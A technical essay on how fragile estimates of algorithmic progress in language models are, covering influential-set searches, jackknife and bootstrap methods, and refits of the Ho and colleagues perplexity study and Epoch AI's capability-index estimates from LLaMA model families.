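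Broderick and colleagues found that removing one of about 16,500 observations changed the sign of microcredit's estimated effect on household profit in Mexico. Such sensitivity can occur even when standard errors are small, and it doesn't necessarily disappear in larger samples. In linear regression, it tends to be high when the residuals vary a lot compared with the explanatory variable. Collinearity leaves little usable variation in release date for estimating b. Broderick and colleagues advise against discarding fragile results and suggest treating them as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations.

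The approximation is weakest for high-leverage models, whose residuals are small. In Case 1, removing B lowers b by 0.083, but the approximation gives 0.031. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) constructed a more extreme failure in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, where one enormous outlier reverses the downward slope of 1,000 points. The outlier has almost no residual, so the approximation selected an ordinary point for removal instead.

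Another of their experiments resembles a cross-model fit. It has 1,000 points that barely differ in the explanatory variable and ten others that lie well away from them. The slope is 7.40 with all the points and −1.04 without the ten. Broderick and colleagues' approximation selected points from both groups, and removing them didn't reverse the sign. Adding up the exact effects of single deletions failed in the same way. A greedy search succeeded by removing the most influential point, refitting and repeating, so that each step took account of the earlier removals. It was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests.

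Greedy searches can still miss the most influential set, because they never put a point back. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an example with five points in which the most influential single point doesn't belong to the most influential set of three, so a search that removes that point first can't find the best set. They found a lasting error of this kind in data from a microcredit trial in Mongolia, although greedy searches usually came close to the largest possible change.

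Their own algorithm finds the best set of a given size without trying them all. Holding the date residuals e and score residuals u fixed, removing a set S lowers b by

(Σe·u over S) / (Σe² over the remaining models)

A set can therefore matter because its products e·u are large, or because little information remains after its removal. The algorithm starts with a guess η for the largest possible value of this ratio and ranks the models by e·u + η·e². It selects as many of the top-ranked models as it may remove, calculates the ratio for that set, and uses the result as the next η. It repeats these steps until the selection stops changing, at which point the selection is optimal. In the paper's speed tests, this took at most six rounds, and removing 100,000 observations out of a million took under 200 milliseconds.

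The formula assumes that e and u stay fixed, but removing A or B changes every other model's e, because their positions help determine the regression of date on compute. As a result, the formula puts the effect of removing B in Case 1 at 0.061 instead of 0.083. For A and B together it gives zero, because their contributions cancel, whereas a refit can't estimate b at all. In Case 2, every residual is zero, so this algorithm and Broderick and colleagues' approximation both predict that removing any set of models leaves the estimate unchanged, and a greedy search has no basis for choosing the first model to remove. A researcher should therefore also try removing the models with the most partial leverage together, whatever the search finds, and refit the whole regression each time.

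### The smallest set that overturns a result

The most useful result is often the smallest number of models whose removal changes the conclusion. Most methods for finding this number look for a change in the sign of one coefficient. Conclusions about a doubling time rarely depend on the sign of b, but a researcher can test any threshold with these methods by subtracting it from the estimate and checking the sign of the difference.

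Suppose the claim is a doubling time under 6 months, which corresponds to b/k above 3.61/6 = 0.602. Replacing log-compute in the regression with log-compute + 0.602 · year changes the date coefficient to b − 0.602k. If k is positive, this coefficient is positive exactly when the doubling time is under 6 months. In Case 1 it is 0.031 with all eight models and −0.102 without B, so removing B alone overturns the claim.

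*Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022) formally defines a regression's stability as the smallest number of observations, counting fractional removals, that must be removed before the coefficient can be zero. This definition suits collinear data well because, if several solutions fit the remaining data equally well, only one of them needs a zero coefficient. In Case 2, one solution after removing A and B is b = 0 and k = 1.5, so the stability of b is at most 2, even though all the residuals are zero.

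Finding a small set of models whose removal overturns a result proves that the result is fragile, but a search can miss such a set, so finding none doesn't prove that the result is robust. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, searched with integer programming, which treats each observation as either kept or removed. They report that ruling out small sets remains hard for regressions with three or more dimensions, and the simple cross-model fit already has three coefficients, counting the constant.

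Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, give algorithms for proving a lower bound on the number of removals needed to reverse a conclusion. One of them handles categorical variables, such as separate constants for each benchmark or developer, which are difficult because removing every model in a category leaves its constant undetermined. They tested it on a study of whether democracies report economic growth more accurately than dictatorships. Earlier methods had found that removing 2.8% of the study's 3,895 observations would reverse its conclusion. They used the new algorithm to prove that removing 0.7% or less could not, so the true minimum is between the two. With about a hundred language models, refitting without each possible set of up to three shows just as conclusively whether removing that few can reverse the result, and in a collinear dataset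 three may be enough.

*Perturbation and scaled Cook's distance* (2012) explains that removing more observations disturbs a regression more to begin with, so Cook's distances are comparable only between sets of the same size. It would be misleading to call a family of six models more influential than a single model just because removing it has a larger effect. It is fairer to compare the family with other sets of six, preferably ones with similar dates and compute.

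Even in ordinary data, the most influential set of models will have some effect, because the search picks the largest effect among many sets. Konrad and Kuschnig's 2025 paper provides a test of whether that effect is excessive. The test splits the rest of the data into blocks, finds the largest effect in each, fits an extreme-value distribution to these and calculates how likely the observed effect would be. This is hard to apply when only a few models are off the trend, because many blocks would contain none of them. Alternatively, we can keep the real dates and compute, simulate scores from the fitted regression with random noise, and repeat the search on each simulated dataset. This shows how much influence we should expect from the models' dates and compute alone.

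### Removing whole developers

Models from one paper or developer can share errors, so removing them together is often more informative than searching over all possible sets, which ignores where the models came from. Each group also requires only one refit.

These refits give a standard error as well, through a method called the clustered jackknife. With G groups,

variance of b = (G − 1)/G · Σ (b without group g − b)²

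MacKinnon and colleagues recommend almost always calculating the jackknife standard error, since in simulations it tends to be more reliable than the usual formula for grouped data, especially when the groups differ a lot. In Case 1, if every model has its own developer, the ordinary standard error of b is 0.033, the usual formula for grouped data gives 0.056, and the jackknife gives 0.110. The actual error in b is 0.083. The first two use residuals that the high leverage of A and B has shrunk, while the jackknife uses the changes in b after refitting. However, the jackknife can't detect masking. In Case 2, all three standard errors are zero even though b is wrong by 0.167.

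If one developer made both A and B, removing that developer leaves b unidentified and the jackknife fails. The software package by MacKinnon and colleagues enters a zero for any coefficient it can't estimate and issues a warning. If that coefficient is the one on date, a reader could easily mistake the zero for evidence of no progress. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the usual tests are likely to be completely unreliable in a closely related case, where only one group received the treatment.

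When a fit has a separate constant for each benchmark, each refit has to estimate those constants again. To save time, researchers sometimes subtract benchmark averages from the data once and then remove developers one by one. But several developers share each benchmark, so the averages still include the removed developer's scores. Constants for each developer don't cause this problem, because each affects only one developer's models.

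### What the bootstrap does

Many researchers calculate confidence intervals with the bootstrap instead. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some models appear several times and others not at all. They refit to the new dataset, repeat this thousands of times and use the spread of the estimates to measure uncertainty.

The chance that a resample of the eight models omits both A and B is (6/8)⁸, or about 10%. The following table shows what happens in Case 1.

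| Off-trend models in the resample | Share of resamples | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 41% | Mostly between 4.5 and 7.2 months |
| Only A | 24% | 7.2 months |
| Only B | 24% | 4.5 months |
| Neither | 10% | Unidentified |

The spread mainly reflects how often each resample includes A and B. In Case 2, every resample that identifies b gives 4.5 months, so the confidence interval has zero width even though the estimate is wrong.

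Adding on-trend models to the dataset doesn't make a resample less likely to omit both A and B. With 60 on-trend models plus A and B, the chance of omitting both rises to 13%, close to its limit of e⁻² for very large datasets. The chance falls only with more off-trend models. If five models provided most of the information on b, a resample would omit all of them less than 1% of the time.

Real on-trend models scatter slightly around the trend, so software will usually return a number for a resample without A and B, but noise mostly determines its value. This is a particular problem for doubling times, which jump from very large positive to very large negative values when b/k passes through zero.

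Suppose three resamples give b/k values of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.01. Their doubling times are 6, 12 and −361 months, which average to a meaningless −114 months. The average of the rates is 0.297, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 12 months. Percentiles of doubling times are also misleading, because −361 ranks below 6 and the resample with no progress is therefore treated as the fastest.

It is therefore better to calculate averages and percentiles of b/k and convert them to doubling times at the end. If the interval for b/k runs from −0.01 to 0.6, the data are compatible with both a doubling time of 6 months and no progress at all. Even b/k becomes unstable if k is close to zero. This can happen in the same resamples, because they determine only the sum of the two coefficients well. A researcher should report how many resamples gave a k near or below zero and how many omitted the main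 off-trend models. Dropping the failed resamples without reporting them would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

Other versions of the bootstrap keep all the models, including A and B, and generate new scores from the fitted values and residuals. But A and B have small residuals, so B's error of 0.5 enters the simulation as only 0.19. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) proposes versions that use the jackknife to generate the new data. In the paper's simulations, these could be much more reliable than existing methods when there were few groups or the groups differed greatly in size. None of them can correct Case 2, where there are no residuals left to rescale.

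## What refits of the 2012 to 2023 perplexity data show

In 2024, Ho and colleagues took a method that Erdil and Besiroglu had used for computer vision in 2022 and applied it to language models. Besides the main estimate, their study contains about ten refits, several of which leave out a large group of models. None of the refits removes one model at a time, but they give some idea of how much the estimate depends on which models are in the data.

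### The data and the curve

Ho and colleagues collected about 410 models from 226 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. They used perplexities on three standard text benchmarks: Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103. The two WikiText benchmarks share a test set of Wikipedia articles, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. They excluded pruned and distilled models, models that retrieve text from a database, and a few other types that they expected to scale differently. About 231 models had all the necessary data.

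The cap of three models per paper then reduced this number, by about 50 according to the main text or 35 according to an appendix. But Ho and colleagues also count 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as LSTMs, after preprocessing. The final fit therefore uses between 180 and 230 models.

The preferred curve is the sum P + Q from the discussion of partial leverage. P depends on the number of parameters, with exponent α and yearly rate μ. Q depends on the amount of training data, with exponent β and yearly rate ν. The three benchmarks share these four coefficients. Ho and colleagues chose this curve from 15 candidates, each fitted with six strengths of penalty on the coefficients. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests how well a curve predicts scores but doesn't measure how much individual models influence the doubling time.

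A yearly rate μ has the same effect on P as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(μ/α) each year, and ν acts on the data in the same way. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The table below shows this calculation for the study's first version, a preprint, and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

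| | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| μ, yearly rate for model size | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| α, exponent for model size | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| ν, yearly rate for data | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| β, exponent for data | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| Growth rate, μ/α + ν/β | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Doubling time from these coefficients | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |
| Published median doubling time | 8.4 months | 6.1 months |

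The published medians come from bootstrap resamples, so they differ slightly from the doubling times calculated from the coefficients.

### Two date terms and one growth rate

In both versions, almost all the estimated progress is in the data term, but neither yearly rate is statistically significant at the 5% level. In the first version, the 95% interval is −0.058 to 0.032 for μ and −0.002 to 0.080 for ν. The interval for the compute doubling time, however, contains only positive values.

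Ho and colleagues explain that the estimates of μ and ν are negatively correlated across bootstrap resamples. Separating the two is the same kind of problem as separating date from compute. Falling loss over time shows that P + Q shrank, but a smaller P or a smaller Q could account for the fall. Only models with an unusual balance between parameters and data help to tell the two effects apart.

The NeurIPS version gives standard errors of 0.021 for μ and 0.022 for ν. These errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the sum, which is estimated at 0.037, is smaller than the 0.030 it would be if they were independent. The sum was positive in 94.9% of 1,000 resamples. The growth rate is a weighted sum that divides μ by 0.083 and ν by 0.030, so an error in ν changes it almost three times as much as an equal error in μ.

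Cross-validation also doesn't show whether developers got better at using parameters or data. With yearly rates of progress for both, the preferred curve has an average squared prediction error of 0.0468 at its best penalty strength. The error is 0.0467 without progress in the use of parameters and 0.0461 without progress in the use of data. It rises to 0.063 without either, so including some progress over time makes the scores much easier to predict.

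Ho and colleagues also tried a curve that uses only total compute and date, which is closer to the simple cross-model fit. Its doubling times are only about 1 to 5 months because the estimated benefit of compute is tiny. The compute exponent is 0.004, so ten times as much compute lowers the part of the loss that depends on scale by only about 1%. In the preferred curve, loss falls roughly with the 0.05 power of compute, or by about 11% for ten times as much compute.

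"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" rejects the compute-only curve because the curve treats parameters and data as interchangeable. It predicts that a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens would do as well as one with 10¹² of each. This is a good objection, since the ratio of tokens to parameters varies by more than five orders of magnitude in the paper's data. The paper also objects that the curve predicts far worse than every alternative, but that is out of date. The curve's prediction error was 0.72 in the first version of the paper but is 0.055 in the NeurIPS version, lower than the 0.063 for the two-part curve without progress.

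### From 8.4 months to 6.1

Ho and colleagues say the versions differ because they fixed errors found in a second review of the data and changed how they combine estimates from different curves. The new way of combining estimates doesn't affect the preferred curve, so the data corrections are the only stated reason its doubling time fell from 8.4 to 6.1 months.

Estimated progress became faster mainly because the corrected dataset implied a smaller benefit from adding training text. The exponent for training data fell from 0.040 to 0.030, while its yearly rate barely changed. The lower exponent alone would raise the growth rate in the first version from 0.96 to 1.26, which is nearly all of the difference.

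Ho and colleagues note that the change was well within their earlier uncertainty range. They don't list the corrected entries in the paper, so we can't tell whether the change came from many small corrections or from a few corrections to models with high leverage.

The two intervals are easy to misread. The first version gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months and the NeurIPS version a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3, so the estimate seems to have become more precise. But a footnote gives 2.4 to 14.8 months for the new estimate, in the same format as the old 95% interval. At the same level of confidence, the new interval is therefore wider. It is also rough at the ends, because it comes from 100 resamples and only two or three of them determine each limit. (Another part of the paper has 2.6 instead of 2.4.)

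The NeurIPS version also has labelling errors. In the figure that shows both distributions of doubling times, the legend swaps the medians. It gives 7.5 months for the preferred curve and 6.1 for the combined estimate, but the main text gives 6.1 and 7.5 respectively, and two appendices also give 6.1 for the preferred curve. The paper labels the combined estimate's interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months as a 95% interval in one place and a 90% interval in others. It must be the 90% interval, because the footnote gives a wider one of 0.9 to 24.6 months.

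The NeurIPS abstract still gives the headline figure of "approximately every 8 months", now for the combined estimate, and Epoch AI's summary of the study still gives the first version's interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a doubling time of 8.4 months implies that efficiency improved about 7,400-fold, while 6.1 months implies about 210,000-fold. Both figures assume that the fit measures progress correctly. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, disputes this assumption because of selection bias, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes it because of scale dependence.

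### Refits that leave out or add models

The table shows median doubling times in months, with intervals in brackets. Intervals are at the 95% level unless marked otherwise.

| Refit | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred fit, at most three models per paper | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| All models from each paper, with correlated errors | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (90%: 1.5 to 9.9) |
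| Tokens seen, unknown epoch counts dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen, unknown epoch counts set to 1 | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown set to 1 | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |
| Non-transformers only | 8.8 (−30.6 to 34.8) | No median given (90%: −11.7 to 8.0) |
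| Only models trained on a benchmark's training set but not its test set | Not reported | 5.7 (90%: 1.7 to 12.6) |

In the refit with all models, the estimated correlation between errors of models from the same paper is about 0.45. Ho and colleagues call this "not very strong", but it greatly reduces the information in a large family of models from one paper. For estimating a family's average performance, n models with correlation ρ provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. The 14 models from the paper on Meta's OPT are therefore equivalent to only about 2.0 independent models, and three of them to about 1.6. The cap of three loses little of this information, but it may lose more about the effect of scale, since models of different sizes from one paper allow a fairly clean comparison.

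In the first version, putting the extra models back changed the median by only 0.3 months. After the data corrections, putting them back changes it by 1.6 months. That is still small compared with the intervals, but the two approaches agree less closely than they did in the first version.

**Models with unknown epoch counts.** An epoch is one pass through the training data. The preferred fit uses dataset size, while the "tokens seen" refits multiply dataset size by the number of epochs. That number was unknown for about 90 models in the first version. Ho and colleagues got an estimate of 3.5 months when they dropped these models and 9.1 months when they assumed one epoch for each.

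The 5.6-month gap is the largest effect of any deletion in the first version, but it doesn't measure influence alone. The longer estimate uses guessed values for the 90 models, which could be very wrong because some papers report between 100 and 1,000 epochs. A cleaner test, which the study doesn't include, would keep the original definition of data and fit the curve only to the models with known epoch counts.

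The data corrections had their largest effect here. With epoch counts set to 1, the median doubling time fell from 9.1 months to 1.7, well below the earlier 95% interval of 4.8 to 16.9. Dropping the models now gives a longer doubling time than keeping them, whereas in the first version it gave a shorter one. The new interval also includes negative values, so Ho and colleagues conclude that this refit shows no significant progress. They distrust the definition anyway, because repeated passes through the same data bring diminishing returns. When the fit allows for those diminishing returns, the two medians are 3.4 and 5.8 months.

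**Transformers.** Without the 103 transformers, the median in the first version hardly changes, at 8.8 months, but the interval becomes useless. It runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months because some resamples show no progress or even decline. (Negative doubling times make such limits hard to interpret, as explained earlier.)

The smaller sample doesn't explain this by itself. The original interval corresponds to between 0.84 and 2.67 doublings a year. Removing 45% of the models at random should widen each side by about a third, giving an interval of roughly 4 to 19 months. The transformers therefore seem to provide more than their share of the information. However, removing them also removes the effect of a real innovation, the transformer architecture. In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues estimate that it was worth 9.6 times as much compute, or almost two years of progress. The non-transformer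 refit shows that the remaining models can't determine the rate alone, but it doesn't show that they didn't improve.

The published coefficients of that separate fit imply a doubling time of about 3.4 months, about half the 6.6 months implied by those of the preferred fit. This is also surprising, because the separate fit gives transformers their own term, which would seem to leave less progress for the yearly rates to explain. The main reason for the shorter doubling time is again the exponent for data, which drops from 0.030 to 0.018.

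Ho and colleagues sorted the models by whether their training text included the benchmark's training and test sets. About 85% had trained on the training set only, 2% on neither and the rest on both. Training on the test set is a reason to distrust a model's score, so it is reassuring that fitting only the 85% lowers the median estimate just slightly, from 6.1 to 5.7 months.

### Estimates from a few models

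Ho and colleagues also estimated progress without the curve. They chose a reference model, found other models with about the same loss and regressed the logarithm of their training compute on release date. In the first version, the compute needed to match Nvidia's Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with 5.9 months for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 6.9 for DeepMind's Gopher.

The results for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 differ by a factor of 2.5, even though the two groups overlap in performance. The Megatron-LM group covers perplexities of about 17.6 to 21.3, and the GPT-2 group covers about 16.3 to 18.7. A modest change in which models count as equally good can change the estimate a lot. Ho and colleagues give this dependence on the reference as a reason not to rely on the method.

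The NeurIPS version gives a figure of 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and replaces the comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher with one for ALiBi, a later transformer variant, which gives 16.6 months. The Megatron-LM plot has only seven named models and the ALiBi plot has six, with three in common. The loss range printed for ALiBi is much lower than the one for Megatron-LM, which is impossible if both use the same scale, because the groups share models. The ALiBi range makes sense if it is in base-10 logarithms, in which case that group covers perplexities of about 15 to 22. With so few points, an error in the estimated compute of the earliest or latest model could easily change the slope enough to move either figure by several months.

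In another check, Ho and colleagues let the rate of progress change at the start of a chosen year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in every case. The difference was much larger for 2017 than for the other years, where it was slight.

This difference may have a cause other than the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Moving the cutoff from 2017 to 2018 reassigns only the models published in 2017, and moving it to 2016 reassigns only those from 2016. If either move removes most of the difference, the estimate for the early period must depend heavily on one year's models, which is plausible because data before 2017 are sparse. Ho and colleagues find no strong evidence of a drastic speedup and conclude that their method is too weak to rule out a smaller one.

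### Which models are off the trend

The study doesn't include partial leverages, but it gives some indication of which kinds of model are off the trend, including small recent models. Researchers kept testing new designs on WikiText with modest budgets even as the largest training runs grew. Examples are the models that later matched Megatron-LM with less compute, such as the Infinity-former and a transformer variant called the B2T connection.

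Large early models are much rarer. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they never directly observe a gain as large as 10,000-fold. That would require an early model trained with a very large amount of compute and a recent one that matched its performance with very little. They think it unlikely that early researchers trained language models at that scale. Much of the evidence about the effect of release date must therefore come from the small recent models, but finding out how much would take a leverage calculation.

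Models with an unusual ratio of training tokens to parameters can also affect the estimated doubling time through α and β, even if their total compute is normal for their date. GPT-3, for example, had only about 1.7 training tokens per parameter.

The exponents may also depend heavily on the models trained with the least and most compute. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In most of that range, the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) have similar slopes despite their different exponents, so the very small and very large models could best distinguish between them.

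An error in any of these models' scores could greatly affect the estimate of progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10% at fixed scale. They cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered its WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to 3.7 years of progress. GPT-2's training data lacked Wikipedia, so its score probably understates how good the methods of its time were. If a model like this is also large for its date, its poor score makes later progress look faster. Switching from whole words to word pieces can lower perplexity by about 30%, equivalent to 3.4 years of progress, and Ho and colleagues warn that this switch may exaggerate the improvement from the first GPT onwards.

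None of this shows that GPT-2 or any other single model determines the result. Ho and colleagues ran leave-one-out refits for cross-validation but published only the prediction errors, not the doubling time with each model removed. No later reanalysis appears to have published those doubling times either. Epoch AI hosts the study's code publicly, so another researcher could repeat the refits and record the doubling times.

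## How one model family moves the capability-index estimates

The perplexity study separated the effects of release date and compute in a single fit. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues first estimated the compute coefficient, k, from families of models that Meta had released in several sizes, and then measured progress over time. Models in a family share a release date and a recipe, so collinearity is not a problem within a family. However, k depends on only twelve models in three families, and one family gives a much faster rate of progress than the other two.

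### Estimating k before b

The paper measures performance with the capability index described earlier. Zero on its scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = quality + k · ln(compute)

Quality is a separate number for each model that reflects how good its algorithms and data are. (The paper calls it b, but here b is still the gain per year at fixed compute.) The estimate has two steps:

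1. Within each family, fit a straight line to capability against ln(compute). Its slope is k. Average the slopes of the families.
2. Subtract k · ln(compute) from each model's capability to get its quality. Then fit a line to quality against release date, using only models that were at the frontier of capability when they came out. Its slope is b.

The average k is 0.168 and b is 0.297, so efficiency grows by a factor of e^(b/k) = 5.9 per year and doubles every 4.7 months.

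A family is usable only if its training compute is known and several of its sizes have enough benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* mentions that compute data for closed models are limited and that coverage of smaller models is patchy. The three families that qualified are LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1.

The paper counts four models in each. Epoch AI's 2026 data list only three sizes of LLaMA 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters), so the fourth model was presumably another version of one of these or a closely related model.

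### Why a low k implies fast progress

Ho and colleagues also repeated the second step with each family's own k:

| Family | k | b (95% interval) | Yearly gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2, July 2023 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1, July 2024 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50) |

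The second step uses the same frontier models in every row, so the rows differ only because of k. Suppose that the capability of these models rises by g a year and the logarithm of their compute by f. Then

b = g − k · f

As in the earlier example with three models, a lower k therefore raises the gain in two ways, because b is higher and is divided by a smaller k.

With LLaMA 2's values, the gain is about 4 times a year. Lowering k from 0.20 to 0.12 without changing b would raise it to about 9 times. The rise in b from 0.26 to 0.40 accounts for the rest of the increase to 20. (The rounded values for LLaMA 3.1 actually give 28. The published gain of 20 fits if k was close to 0.125 before rounding.)

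The intervals in the table are too narrow because they include the uncertainty in b but not in k, which for each family is the slope of a line through about four points. To allow for this, Ho and colleagues quote an overall range of 1 to 50 times a year, which simply covers the intervals of all three families. Their summary of the paper for a wider audience gives only the central figure of six.

Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of LLaMA 3.1 than of the other families because its rate of progress is well above the central estimates of earlier studies. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, could explain this. It would raise the small models' scores without adding to their recorded compute, flattening the line and lowering k. But as far as Ho and colleagues know, Meta didn't distil the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models. The researchers kept the family because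 they had no strong reason to exclude it.

### Leaving out one family at a time

The paper doesn't include estimates with one family removed, so the results below are rough calculations from the rounded values above. For a fixed set of frontier models, b is linear in k, so averaging the remaining families' values of b gives the right b for their average k.

| Families used | k | b | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
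|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.167 | 0.32 | 7× | 4.3 months |
| Without LLaMA | 0.16 | 0.33 | 8× | 4.0 months |
| Without LLaMA 2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 10× | 3.6 months |
| Without LLaMA 3.1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 4× | 5.6 months |

The first row gives 7 times instead of the published 6 because the paper's overall b, 0.297, is lower than the family values imply. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The other rows are best compared with the first row's 7.

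In proportional terms, LLaMA 2 is almost as influential as LLaMA 3.1. Removing LLaMA 3.1 divides the estimated yearly gain by about 1.6, and removing LLaMA 2 multiplies it by about 1.5. LLaMA 3.1 stands out because the other two families give similar estimates, at 5 and 4 times a year. But the same company released those two families within five months of each other, so the similarity is weak evidence that the LLaMA 3.1 estimate is the wrong one.

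LLaMA 3.1 is also the only one of the three trained at close to frontier scale. Epoch AI estimates that the largest LLaMA model used about a fortieth of GPT-4's training compute, and that the largest LLaMA 3.1 model used nearly twice GPT-4's. If extra compute helps less at larger scales, the low slope may be more relevant to frontier models.

The estimate also depends on the method of averaging. The median k of 0.18 gives a fivefold gain per year, whereas averaging the three published gains directly gives almost tenfold.

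Removing Meta's models would leave no estimate of k. Ho and colleagues found one usable family from another developer, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but only by including distilled models, which they had excluded from the main analysis. Its k is 0.15 and its yearly gain is 8 times. The average k of the four families is 0.1625, and the overall gain is about 5 times a year. Adding the fourth family also reduces the influence of LLaMA 3.1, whose removal now raises the average k by 9% instead of 14%.

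### Estimating k from all models

Ho and colleagues also estimated k in two ways using every model with a compute estimate. In one, they regressed capability on compute alone, then carried out the second step as before. In the other, they used the simple cross-model fit, which includes both compute and date.

The paper reports some of these results for models at the frontier of quality instead of capability. These are the models with the highest quality so far, which may be small models that perform unusually well for their compute. The choice of frontier changes the estimate, so only results for the same frontier are directly comparable.

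| Source of k | k | Models used for b | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three families | 0.168 | Capability frontier | 6× (1 to 50) |
| Three families | 0.168 | Quality frontier | 9× (3 to 40) |
| Compute alone | 0.22 | Capability frontier | 2.7× (1.1 to 6.5) |
| Compute alone | 0.22 | Quality frontier | 3.5× (2.6 to 4.8) |
| Compute and date together | About 0.12 | All models | 20× (7 to 40) |

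Using compute alone lowers the estimate from 6 to 2.7 on one frontier and from 9 to 3.5 on the other. Comparing the 3.5 with the 6 would be misleading because they come from different frontiers.

The paper doesn't state k for the last row, but b is 0.37 and the gain is 20, so k must be about 0.12. (The printed formula for this regression has no constant. The fit must have included one, since k · ln(compute) alone would be several times larger than any model's capability.)

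The last two methods disagree because newer models tend to have more compute. If a regression leaves out the date, compute gets credit for some of the progress that came with time. For a least-squares fit to the same models,

k from compute alone = k + b · d

where k and b come from the joint regression and d is the slope of a regression of release date on ln(compute). If both fits used the same models, the published results imply that d is about 0.26 years. In other words, models with ten times as much compute came out about seven months later on average. That modest tendency is enough to raise k from 0.12 to 0.22.

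The error also carries over into the second step. If that step used all the models, b would be multiplied by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between release date and ln(compute). A correlation of 0.7 would remove about half of the estimated progress.

In the earlier example where every model lies exactly on the trend, the regression on compute alone would give a k of 1.83. With that k, growth in compute would account for the whole yearly rise of 1.1 points, so the second step would give an estimate of zero progress. Ho and colleagues recognise that this method overestimates k and underestimates progress. The method uses many more models, which makes the interval narrow, but the interval doesn't account for the bias, so 2.6 to 4.8 is not a reliable range for the true rate.

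The joint regression removes this bias but depends heavily on off-trend models, as explained earlier. It may also put k too low, because the compute figures contain errors. Random errors in an explanatory variable pull its coefficient towards zero. In this regression, k shrinks by a factor of

V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true log-compute that date can't explain and N is the variance of the errors. The closer the models lie to the trend, the smaller V is and the more damage the same errors do. The date coefficient then absorbs part of the lost effect, which makes progress look faster still.

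The family slopes of 0.12 to 0.20 lie between these two results or at the lower end of their range. This is reassuring, but the methods aren't independent, because they use the same capability scores and many of the same compute estimates. Another check in the paper, which follows models within narrow bands of capability, gave a median of about 10 times a year.

### The same families in the 2026 index

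Epoch AI has updated the index several times since the paper, but its page on software progress lists no new index-based estimate of the yearly gain. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* repeated the paper's estimates of 6, 10 and 20 times.

The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit instead of the paper's least-squares fit, and a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

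Epoch AI has also published index scores and compute estimates for all three LLaMA families, with data up to May 2026. These data make it possible to repeat the first step and see how much each slope depends on a single model. The slopes below are least-squares estimates from these data, in index points per unit of ln(compute).

| Family | Slope | Range of slopes with one model removed |
|---|---|---|
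| LLaMA | 5.3 | 5.0 to 5.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 5.5 | 3.6 to 6.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 to 5.3 |

LLaMA 3.1 still has the lowest slope, but the gap is smaller than in the paper and comes from the upper end of the family. The slope is 5.3 between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, the same as for the original LLaMA, but only 2.2 between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models. Compute might bring diminishing returns at this scale, or the largest model might have done poorly for reasons specific to it. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

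The smallest and largest models have 53% and 47% of the partial leverage for the LLaMA 3.1 slope, and the middle one has almost none, so an error in either the smallest or the largest has a large effect on the slope. In a later version of the index, Epoch AI gives the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, a 90% interval of 104 to 121 points. If the other two scores stay fixed, scores in that interval give slopes from about 2 to 7, a range that includes the slopes of both other families.

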